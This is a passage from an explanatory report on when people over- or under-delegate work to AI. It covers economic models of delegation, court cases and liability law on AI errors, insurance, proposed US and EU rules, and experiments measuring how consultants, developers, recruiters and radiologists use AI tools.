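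where *T* is the sum of the AI's precision, the person's precision and the precision of what everyone knew at the start. The second term is the penalty for the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, the AI's help always reduces the error. Above one half, it helps only if

AI's precision > (2 × overlap − 1) × (person's precision + starting precision)

If the overlap is 0.7 and the person and the starting knowledge each have a precision of 1, the AI needs a precision above 0.8.

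| AI's precision | Error of the person alone | Error of the person with AI | Error of the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.526 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.455 |

The weak AI in the first row is still useful, because a person who allowed for the overlap would reduce the error to 0.489. To do that, people need to know which evidence the AI used. Telling them how accurate it is wouldn't help here, because they already know. The framework also suggests training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

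In Qi and Wang's model, AI does harm when it is moderately good but workers think it is very good, and the harm disappears when the AI is good enough to use unchecked. In the double-counting model, the harm comes instead from a weak AI that repeats what people know.

The same research group later added trust to the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, defining it as the weight a person gives the AI relative to the weight it deserves. Low trust can protect people who count evidence twice, so raising trust to its proper level may make them less accurate. The firm in Qi and Wang's model also gains a little from sceptical workers, but in this model scepticism improves the decisions themselves.

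The group then looked for these effects in ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, even though they gave its answers only about 28% of the weight they warranted. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With trust this low, even people who ignored the overlap completely would be harmed only if it exceeded about 86%, so double counting was not a serious problem in these data. The data are also inconsistent with people ignoring the overlap completely. However, school-style questions may not be typical, and a doctor and an AI reading the same scan probably share far more evidence.

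Trusting the AI too little lowered accuracy more than trusting it too much. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker's final answer was GPT-4o's 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the answer more likely to be right chose GPT-4o's 92% of the time, and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. The rule was based only on the workers' stated confidence and the AI's record on each question. The same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for people working with Llama, the weaker AI, because those workers could also read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which helped them more than better-calibrated trust would have.

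## Who bears the cost of errors

The cutoff rule in the first section assumed that one decision-maker pays for the worker's time, the AI and any errors. Usually these costs fall on different people. For example, a worker might delegate a report to the AI, and the firm might send it to a client who loses money because of an error and is never compensated. Anyone who saves effort by delegating but bears only part of the loss has a reason to delegate too much, even if they know exactly how competent the AI is.

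### Over-delegation without a false belief

Huang and colleagues give the worker and the firm (they call it the institution) separate utilities, numbers for how good an outcome is for each of them. Let *p* be the probability that the finished task is right and *k* the cost of the worker's effort:

worker's utility = *b* × *p* − *l* × (1 − *p*) − *k*

firm's utility = *B* × *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*) − *ξ* × *k*

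The worker gains *b* from a success and loses *l* from a failure, while the firm gains *B* or loses *L*. *ξ* is the share of the worker's effort that counts against the firm's payoff, for example as pay for a heavier workload. In the default example, *b* is 8, *l* is 6, *B* is 14, *L* is 12 and *ξ* is 0.3. Success instead of failure is therefore worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the firm.

The AI is right 65% of the time and costs nothing to run, and the worker is right 75% of the time. Suppose the worker can't recognise the AI's errors, so checking would be pointless.

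| Cost of doing the task oneself | Who does the task | Worker's utility | Firm's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Worker | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | AI | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | Worker | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | AI | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Suppose the worker can save effort worth 3 by delegating. Delegating also lowers the chance of success by 0.1, which costs the worker 1.4, so the worker gains 1.6 overall. The firm loses 1.7, even though the worker isn't mistaken about anything.

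If doing the task costs the worker 1, delegating it leaves the worker 0.4 worse off, so a worker who correctly judges the AI's accuracy does the task alone. Only a worker who thinks the AI is right more than about 68% of the time would delegate. A worker who thinks it is right 75% of the time expects to gain 1 by delegating but loses 0.4, and the firm loses 2.3.

Correct information would stop the worker whose own work costs 1 from delegating, but not the one whose own work costs 3, who already has it. A penalty for failure could stop that worker if it made the gap between success and failure worth more than 30 to them instead of 14. The job would then leave them with a utility of about −2.5, so they would probably quit or ask for more pay. No penalty would stop the worker who believes that the AI is right 75% of the time. They think the AI is exactly as good as they are, so they expect to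 be penalized equally often either way, and delegating saves effort.

Stopping the delegation may not always be best for the firm. If the worker's and the firm's utilities are on the same scale, delegation lowers their total by only 0.1 when the worker's own work costs 3, because the worker gains nearly as much as the firm loses. The firm could let the worker delegate and pay less for the job. When the worker's own work costs 1, the total falls by 2.7, and no such bargain is possible.

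### Why behaviour jumps

In this model, a worker delegates either every task or none, rather than gradually delegating more as the AI improves. For any given amount of checking, each additional task delegated changes the worker's utility by the same amount, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

A worker who can't check the AI's work does everything themselves when their own work costs less than 1.4 and delegates everything when it costs more. At a cost of 1.41, delegating gains the worker 0.01 and lowers the firm's utility by about 2.2. A better AI can leave the firm worse off for the same reason. If the AI improves from 65% to 70% and the worker's own work costs 1, the worker switches from working alone to delegating, and the firm's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

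Workers who can recognise errors can check the AI's work. In the example, checking effort ranges from 0 to 1, and its cost to the worker equals the effort level. More effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes each faulty task at the usual cost. The next table compares workers whose own work costs 3 and who differ only in how many of the AI's errors they would catch at full effort.

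| Errors caught at full effort | Effort the worker chooses | Errors actually caught | Worker's gain from having the AI | Firm's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | None | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| 38% | 0.43 | 20% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 38% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 67% | 0.65 | 56% | 2.4 | 1.8 |

All four workers delegate every task and are better off for it. The firm gains only from workers who would catch more than about 43% of errors at full effort. Workers who would catch less than about 28% don't check at all, because even the first moment of checking isn't worth the effort to them.

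A worker who gets slightly better at checking the AI's work can leave the firm worse off. A worker whose own work costs 1 does everything alone until they could catch about 41% of the AI's errors at full effort. At that point they switch to delegating everything and checking at three quarters of full effort. They then catch 35% of the errors, the chance of a right result falls from 75% to 74%, and the firm loses about 0.2.

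The jumps depend on the assumption that delegating each additional task is worth the same. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers split their tasks between themselves and the AI, and the change becomes gradual, but the firm still has losses.

The numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the effects visible. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% when using the AI, and took about a third less time with the AI. This fits the trade-off in the model, in which the clinician saves time while someone else bears the errors. But the difference in accuracy is two cases, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test.

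### Losses that land on customers

A firm can over-delegate in the same way when its customers bear part of the cost of errors. In the first section's example (a $30 worker who is right 95% of the time and a $2 AI), a firm that bears the whole $200 error cost should use the AI when the AI's competence is above 0.81. If the firm bears only $50 and customers bear the rest, its cutoff drops to 0.39.

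At a competence of 0.50, the firm saves $5.50 a task by using the AI, while its customers lose an extra $67.50. The firm judges the AI's competence correctly, but it delegates the same tasks as a firm that bears all the costs and overestimates that competence by 0.42. An observer therefore couldn't tell the two firms apart from their delegation choices alone.

How much of the loss customers absorb depends on whether they notice it and whether getting the money back is worth the trouble. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how much trouble that can be. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The reply was that passengers could fly first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's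 Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, which ruled in February 2024.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The airline could have found the error far more easily than its passengers. The passenger, Moffatt, won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

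Few people would pursue a claim of this size for more than a year, so the ruling probably moved little of the total cost back to firms. Some customers never find out that an answer was wrong, and a customer who pays a late fee after bad advice may blame themselves. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that a bank's chatbot could lead people to choose the wrong product or incur fees.

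Business clients have more leverage, but they too recover only part of the cost. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the last instalment of a fee of about A$440,000 to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Christopher Rudge, a university researcher, had found that the firm's report on a system for penalising welfare recipients cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. A month later The Independent, a Canadian news site, found citations of nonexistent papers in a health workforce plan that Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million to write. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it would correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

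In both cases an outsider did the checking for free. A consultancy also rarely refunds more than its fee, while a government that acts on a bad report can lose much more. Bad press may have cost Deloitte more than the refund did, but firms face that loss only when their errors become public.

### Lawyers who sign the work

A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, so courts can hold the person who delegated the work responsible for its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. In 2024, the American Bar Association confirmed in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers who use generative AI remain responsible for the result and must check it as closely as the tool and task require.

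The penalties vary widely. In July 2026, an appeal court that suspected AI was behind a lawyer's fake citations imposed sanctions and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). A New York judge went further and ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations. The judge then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. Those lawyers had already tried to collect the money and got what the judge called the "runaround".

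By a rough calculation, if checking the citations takes an hour worth $400, a $3,000 fine gives a lawyer a financial reason to check only when the chance of being fined for not checking is above about 13%. With a $39,000 bill, the threshold falls to about 1%. These figures ignore the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may matter more. Still, a federal judge in Alabama concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that fines and embarrassment weren't enough, and disqualified three lawyers from the case.

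Bigger penalties can't prevent errors that come from ignorance. One of the lawyers in *Mata* testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT could make up cases. He resembles the worker in Huang and colleagues' model who thinks the AI is as capable as they are, and a heavier fine would only have made his mistake more expensive. Warnings have since become widespread, so lawyers who make the same mistake today have probably more often skipped a check they knew they should make than been unaware of the risk, though a court can't easily tell the difference.

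Responsibility is also harder to assign when several people handle the work. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over AI-invented legal authorities in one brief, but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The fines in effect fell on the attorneys who had had a real chance to check the brief.

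When a lawyer cites decisions that AI made up, the error also harms other people. Opposing lawyers and judges spend hours looking for the decisions, and recover the expense only if a court orders it. If a judge ends the case as a sanction, the client loses, usually without having had any say in whether the lawyer used AI.

### Vendor contracts and insurance

The vendor usually knows more than anyone else about how an AI performs, but pays for few of its errors. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals require users to evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it. They cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Business contracts also often cap liability at 12 months of payments.

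Suppose a firm pays a vendor $2 per task for an AI to do 120,000 tasks a year. If the AI gets 10% of them wrong and each error costs the firm $200, the errors cost $2.4 million a year. A liability cap of 12 months' fees would limit the firm's claim to $240,000, a tenth of the loss, and the firm would first have to show that the vendor was liable.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. A vendor has some control over copyright claims because it controls the training data, but it has much less control over what a customer does with a wrong answer, which may be why it won't cover the resulting losses.

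Courts have given some weight to vendors' warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Warnings protect a vendor less when its software makes decisions on a customer's behalf. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The judge reasoned that employers had plausibly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their agent. The ruling didn't settle whether Workday had discriminated.

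A firm that can't pass the loss to its vendor may try to pass it to an insurer, but insurers have begun to refuse. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for claims involving any use of AI, meant for policies that cover directors, professionals and other advisers. Where insurers use such exclusions, the firm that delegated the task bears the loss and has more reason to check the AI's work. A small firm may be unable to pay, however, in which case its customers bear the loss.

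Other insurers sell cover for the errors themselves. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. To price such a policy, the insurer has to measure how well the AI performs, so the premium gives the buyer some idea of its competence. Because the policies cover only a decline in performance, a firm that knew from the start that its chatbot was wrong one time in seven would not be covered for errors at that rate.

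### Liability law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A contract can't exclude this liability.

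The directive also deals with the gap in knowledge between a vendor and its users. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When the technology is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively hard, the court can also presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely.

Most of the losses in this section would fall outside the directive. It covers individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. A purely financial loss such as Moffatt's doesn't count, and neither does a company's loss from a faulty report. Under the directive's recitals, information by itself is not a product, so it's unclear how courts will treat harm from a chatbot's bad advice. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive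 that would have made it easier to sue firms for careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against those firms still depend on each country's contract and negligence law.

The United States has no federal liability law for AI. Under state law, a firm that uses an AI is generally liable for its own negligence and promises. Air Canada was similarly held liable in Canada. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that act on their own.

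The SAFE AI Act would fill part of this gap. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would make frontier model developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an ambitious liability regime and notes that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. The bill would also provide for civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

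The typical case for this rule is an agent that breaks into another company's computers. A wrong figure in a report the user requested is probably not an unintended action against a third party, and it hurts the user first. So the draft would have little direct effect on ordinary office work.

Several other bills in Congress would place the loss elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who would bear the loss |
| --- | --- |
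| CLAIM Act draft (Rep. Lori Trahan, October 2026) | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents that hack others, with criminal as well as civil liability |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, under product liability rules, with the firm using the AI standing in if it can't reach the developer |
| RISE Act (2025) | Mostly the professional who uses the AI, if the developer has disclosed enough about it |

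*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley–Murphy bill. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to covering ordinary business use. The bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a "deployer" as anyone who operates an AI system for their own personal or commercial use, or for use by somebody else. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay in its place, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. The bill would also void clauses that unreasonably limit the developer's liability (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*), so vendors could no longer rely on the caps described above.

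Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would impose a duty of care on both AI developers and the firms that deploy AI. But under the draft's product liability title, a deployer could be liable only for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it, according to a summary from Blackburn's office. Trusting a chatbot too much is neither, so this title would not make a firm liable for over-delegation.

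### Making the person who delegates pay

The most direct remedy for over-delegation is to make whoever decides to delegate bear the cost of errors. If workers make that decision, the result depends on the worker. Huang and colleagues consider a firm that gives the worker part of its gain from each success. Suppose the firm gives the worker 1 of the 14 it gains, and none of its workers can recognise the AI's errors.

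A worker whose own work costs 1.45 stops delegating, and the firm gains 1.4. A worker whose own work costs 1 was already working alone, so the firm pays 0.75 for nothing. A worker whose own work costs 3 keeps delegating, and the firm loses 0.65. The firm would need to know each worker's costs to get this right, much as it would need to know each worker's beliefs to charge them correctly for AI use. (Paying people for the checking itself is a separate remedy with its own problems.)

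Workers who pay for errors but keep none of the savings will also use the AI too little. In the first section's example, the firm saves $18 by delegating a task on which the AI's competence is 0.90. A worker who had to pay $200 for every error would expect to pay $20 after delegating the task and $10 after doing it alone, so they would refuse the AI unless the time it saved them was worth more than $10. A lawyer who bills by the hour and faces discipline for one invented citation may reason the same way.

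Charging the firm avoids this, because the firm then gets both the savings and the loss. A firm that has to compensate customers in full returns to the correct cutoff of 0.81. The tribunal required roughly this of Air Canada, for the one customer who complained. Full compensation doesn't correct the firm's beliefs, so a firm that overestimates the AI by 0.2 would still lose $8 a task. But because it would now be losing its own money, it would have a good reason to test the AI before relying on it and to look at what happens to customers afterwards.

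### Making the one who knows the AI pay

If the vendor compensates the firm for every error and includes the expected cost in its price, the firm can choose correctly without any belief about the AI, because the price reflects the AI's competence. A task on which the AI's competence is 0.90 then costs $22, and one on which it is 0.70 costs $62. The worker costs $40 per task, errors included, so the firm gives the first task to the AI and the second to the worker.

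A guarantee that compensates the firm for errors works only if the vendor can price each task separately. With a single price, a fully compensated firm no longer cares which tasks the AI gets wrong, and hands over everything as long as the price is below $40. If competence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, errors cost the vendor an average of $50 per task, so it needs to charge $52. No price suits both sides, even though the AI is cheaper on 38% of the tasks. Vendors of general-purpose chatbots are close to this situation, since they know how a model does on benchmarks but not what a given customer will ask or how much a mistake will cost. A vendor that sells software for one narrow job, such as reading invoices, is much better placed to offer the guarantee.

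A fully compensated firm also has no reason to check. The $10 check in the first section catches three errors in four, but skipping it would save the firm $10 while the vendor paid for the errors. The usual solution in the economics of tort law, which goes back to John Prather Brown's work in the 1970s, is to make the injurer pay unless the victim was careless too. This gives both sides a reason to take care. Under this rule, the vendor would pay unless the firm had checked less than a careful user would. A court would have to decide what a careful user does with a tool whose competence changes every few months, often using evidence about a model that no longer exists.

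The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes a model law for US states that divides the loss among developers, distributors and deployers according to how much each contributed to the harm. Any of them could have to pay the whole amount first, so a victim wouldn't need to work out who was at fault before recovering anything. The institute's companion proposal would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Both would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

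A law can also leave the loss with the user and require the developer to disclose information about the AI tool, as the RISE Act would. According to the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, quoted in PYMNTS, doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would keep the duty to verify AI output, and developers would have to publish model specifications so that professionals can decide which tools to use. In return, developers would get a conditional shield from lawsuits (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls liability the "stick" and this kind of immunity the "carrot", which developers would earn by accepting outside audits and publishing information.

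Disclosure helps only if it describes performance on the user's own tasks, not just an average score. The shield could also remove the vendor's main reason to be accurate about its product, unless regulators punish false claims, as they sometimes do. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The detector was 53% accurate in independent testing. A customer who believed the advertisement would have overestimated the tool's accuracy by 45 percentage points, and could not have made up for that by choosing carefully which texts to check.

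## Experiments with workers using AI tools

A worker who gives an AI the wrong task may have misjudged the AI's competence or may have another reason, such as saving effort. The choice looks the same in either case, but an experiment can separate these causes if the researchers ask workers what they believe or give everyone the same information about the AI. Many experiments with workers did neither, so they give better evidence that people misallocated tasks than of why they did.

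### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, describes the 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group that made the word "jagged" popular. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to receive no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short training in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants, 385, worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing new products for a fictional shoe company. Those with AI finished 12% more tasks than those without it and took 25% less time, and graders rated their work over 40% higher. The other 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task to be hard for GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended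 on details in the interviews.

Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the training. Consultants with GPT-4 could have ignored it and done as well as the group without it, so having the tool caused about one in six of those who would otherwise have been right to choose the wrong brand. Among the trained consultants, it was more than one in four.

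Training may have done harm by encouraging people to use GPT-4 more, or to trust it more. But each group had only about 125 people, and with groups that small, a 10-point gap would appear about one time in ten even if training made no difference. The evidence that training did harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

These results come from the consultants' answers, not from their statements about GPT-4's competence. Some may have believed it could handle the case, while others may have doubted it but used it to save effort. Graders also rated written advice from consultants with AI more highly, even when it recommended the wrong brand, so a wrong answer wouldn't have looked weak to the consultant who submitted it. Because the researchers chose a case they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such cases in ordinary work.

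As of December 2026, frontier models no longer fail in this way. They routinely combine spreadsheets with written documents, and a consultant who refused to use one for this case would probably be making the opposite mistake. Models still fall short on other office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A consultant today can still misjudge which tasks to hand over, but the 2023 results do not show which ones.

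### Developers who believed AI had saved them time

In its 2025 trial, METR did ask workers what they believed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who maintain open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

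The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took two hours on average. For each one, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
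| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The results are compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, the developers were wrong to think that AI had sped them up. Suppose a developer who earns $150 an hour, the rate METR paid, would need two hours for a task without AI. At the measured slowdown, using AI would add $57 to the cost of the task, but the developer would think it had saved $60.

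A belief about how much time AI saves is only partly a belief about its competence, because the time saved also depends on how long it takes to write the request, wait for the answer and check it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got from Cursor, and three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code. So they may have known that the AI was often wrong and still underestimated how much time they lost to its errors.

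Developers can stop using AI when it slows them down, so those who had correct beliefs and only wanted to finish quickly shouldn't have lost time. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism as a likely cause of the slowdown, since it would lead developers to use AI where it didn't help. In the screen recordings, developers used AI on 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to. They lost more time on tasks they already knew how to do, which they should have done without AI. The evidence on this point is only moderate, because splitting 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each.

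The developers' time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the effect of using AI.

The METR trial shows that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but not that this misjudgment caused them to use AI too much. Several developers said that being in an experiment had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively, though those who said they had used it as usual didn't clearly lose less time than the rest. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Since METR paid them by the hour, they lost no pay by working in an easier but slower way. A developer could therefore have chosen AI because it was easier while also being wrong about its speed.

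People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that those with Copilot were 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

| | Believed gain in speed | Measured gain |
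| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot on a small new program | 35% | 56% |
| Early 2025 tools on large, familiar projects | 20% | −19% |

The measured effects are 75 points apart, while the beliefs are only 15 points apart. The two groups worked in different years with different tools, so this comparison is weak evidence. It is consistent with people reporting a general impression that AI helps somewhat, which changes little with the task. That would be a serious problem for allocation, because workers need to know which tasks AI helps with a lot and which it makes worse.

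### Whether the slowdown still holds

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and probably no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The estimated time savings, about 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown.

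METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because of who took part and what they worked on. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who work on something else while an AI agent runs also can't easily say how long each task took.

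Some of this selection had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks from the study that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The true slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%. The participant found it plausible that AI had slowed them down at the time, but much harder to believe a few months later, after better models came out.

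Developers who refuse to work without AI show strong confidence in it, but their refusal doesn't show whether that confidence is correct. They might refuse because AI makes them much more productive, because they wrongly believe it does, or because they dislike going back to typing everything. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could describe a loss of either speed or comfort.

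Workers' estimates of their own gains have grown far beyond what METR measured in its trials. In its survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast (the medians for the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times). Taking 18% less time means working only 1.2 times as fast, and even the most favourable figure consistent with the second study, 38% less time, means 1.6 times. The survey covered different people and slightly later tools, and the trial missed the tasks that AI helps most, so the true gain may be well above 1.2. But METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains in value of 10 times or more. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

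METR has since started giving AI to all participants to avoid the problem of refusals. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The result shows how quickly a developer's idea of what AI can do may go out of date, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saves compared with working alone, because both groups used AI.

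### AI agents and the people who review their work

Firm records also provide evidence on AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data on 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared firms that had adopted coding assistants or agents with firms that hadn't yet. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains only partly carried over to the amount of software firms produced.

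When developers used agents, work accumulated in code review, where a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. If an agent saves a developer 60 minutes on a change but adds 25 minutes to a colleague's review and 20 minutes of revisions for the developer, the firm saves 15 minutes. A developer who remembers only the 60 minutes saved will think the agent saves four times as much time as it does.

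That developer might also know about the reviewer's extra work and not mind, because somebody else does it. Chen and Stratton's data are records of work, so we can't tell from them which of these is happening. The firms also chose when to adopt, so other changes they made at the same time could explain some of the difference.

### Recruiters who paid less attention to a better algorithm

Workers can also get worse at checking an AI's output when the AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an algorithm whose quality he varied at random.

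Recruiters with the better algorithm judged applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Those with the worse algorithm spent more time on each application, were less likely to simply accept its recommendation, and got better at working with it over time. The more experienced recruiters drove these effects.

In Dell'Acqua's explanation, even recruiters with correct beliefs gain less from reading closely when the algorithm is better. But that alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy fell. In Lijo's model of checking, described earlier, a worker with correct beliefs relaxes just enough to keep the final error rate unchanged as the AI improves. The recruiters relaxed more than that. They may have overestimated the better algorithm, or their attention may have dropped suddenly once close reading no longer seemed worthwhile, much as workers in Huang and colleagues' model switch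 from doing everything themselves to delegating everything. The time recruiters spent and the candidates they chose are consistent with both explanations.

A firm should be careful about concluding that it should buy a worse algorithm. It could instead let the better one decide alone and give the recruiters other work, if the algorithm is accurate enough without them.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

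Many professionals use AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, where 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, sometimes with both and sometimes with neither. The radiologists stated the probability that the patient had each possible condition.

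The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't improve their readings on average. The predictions improved readings when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The radiologists also took longer with the predictions. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their readings.

Because the radiologists stated probabilities, the researchers could work out how much weight they gave the AI. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is 16 times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without it. If the two judgements are independent, the radiologist should multiply the odds by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 16, which is 4, and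 ends up at 50%.

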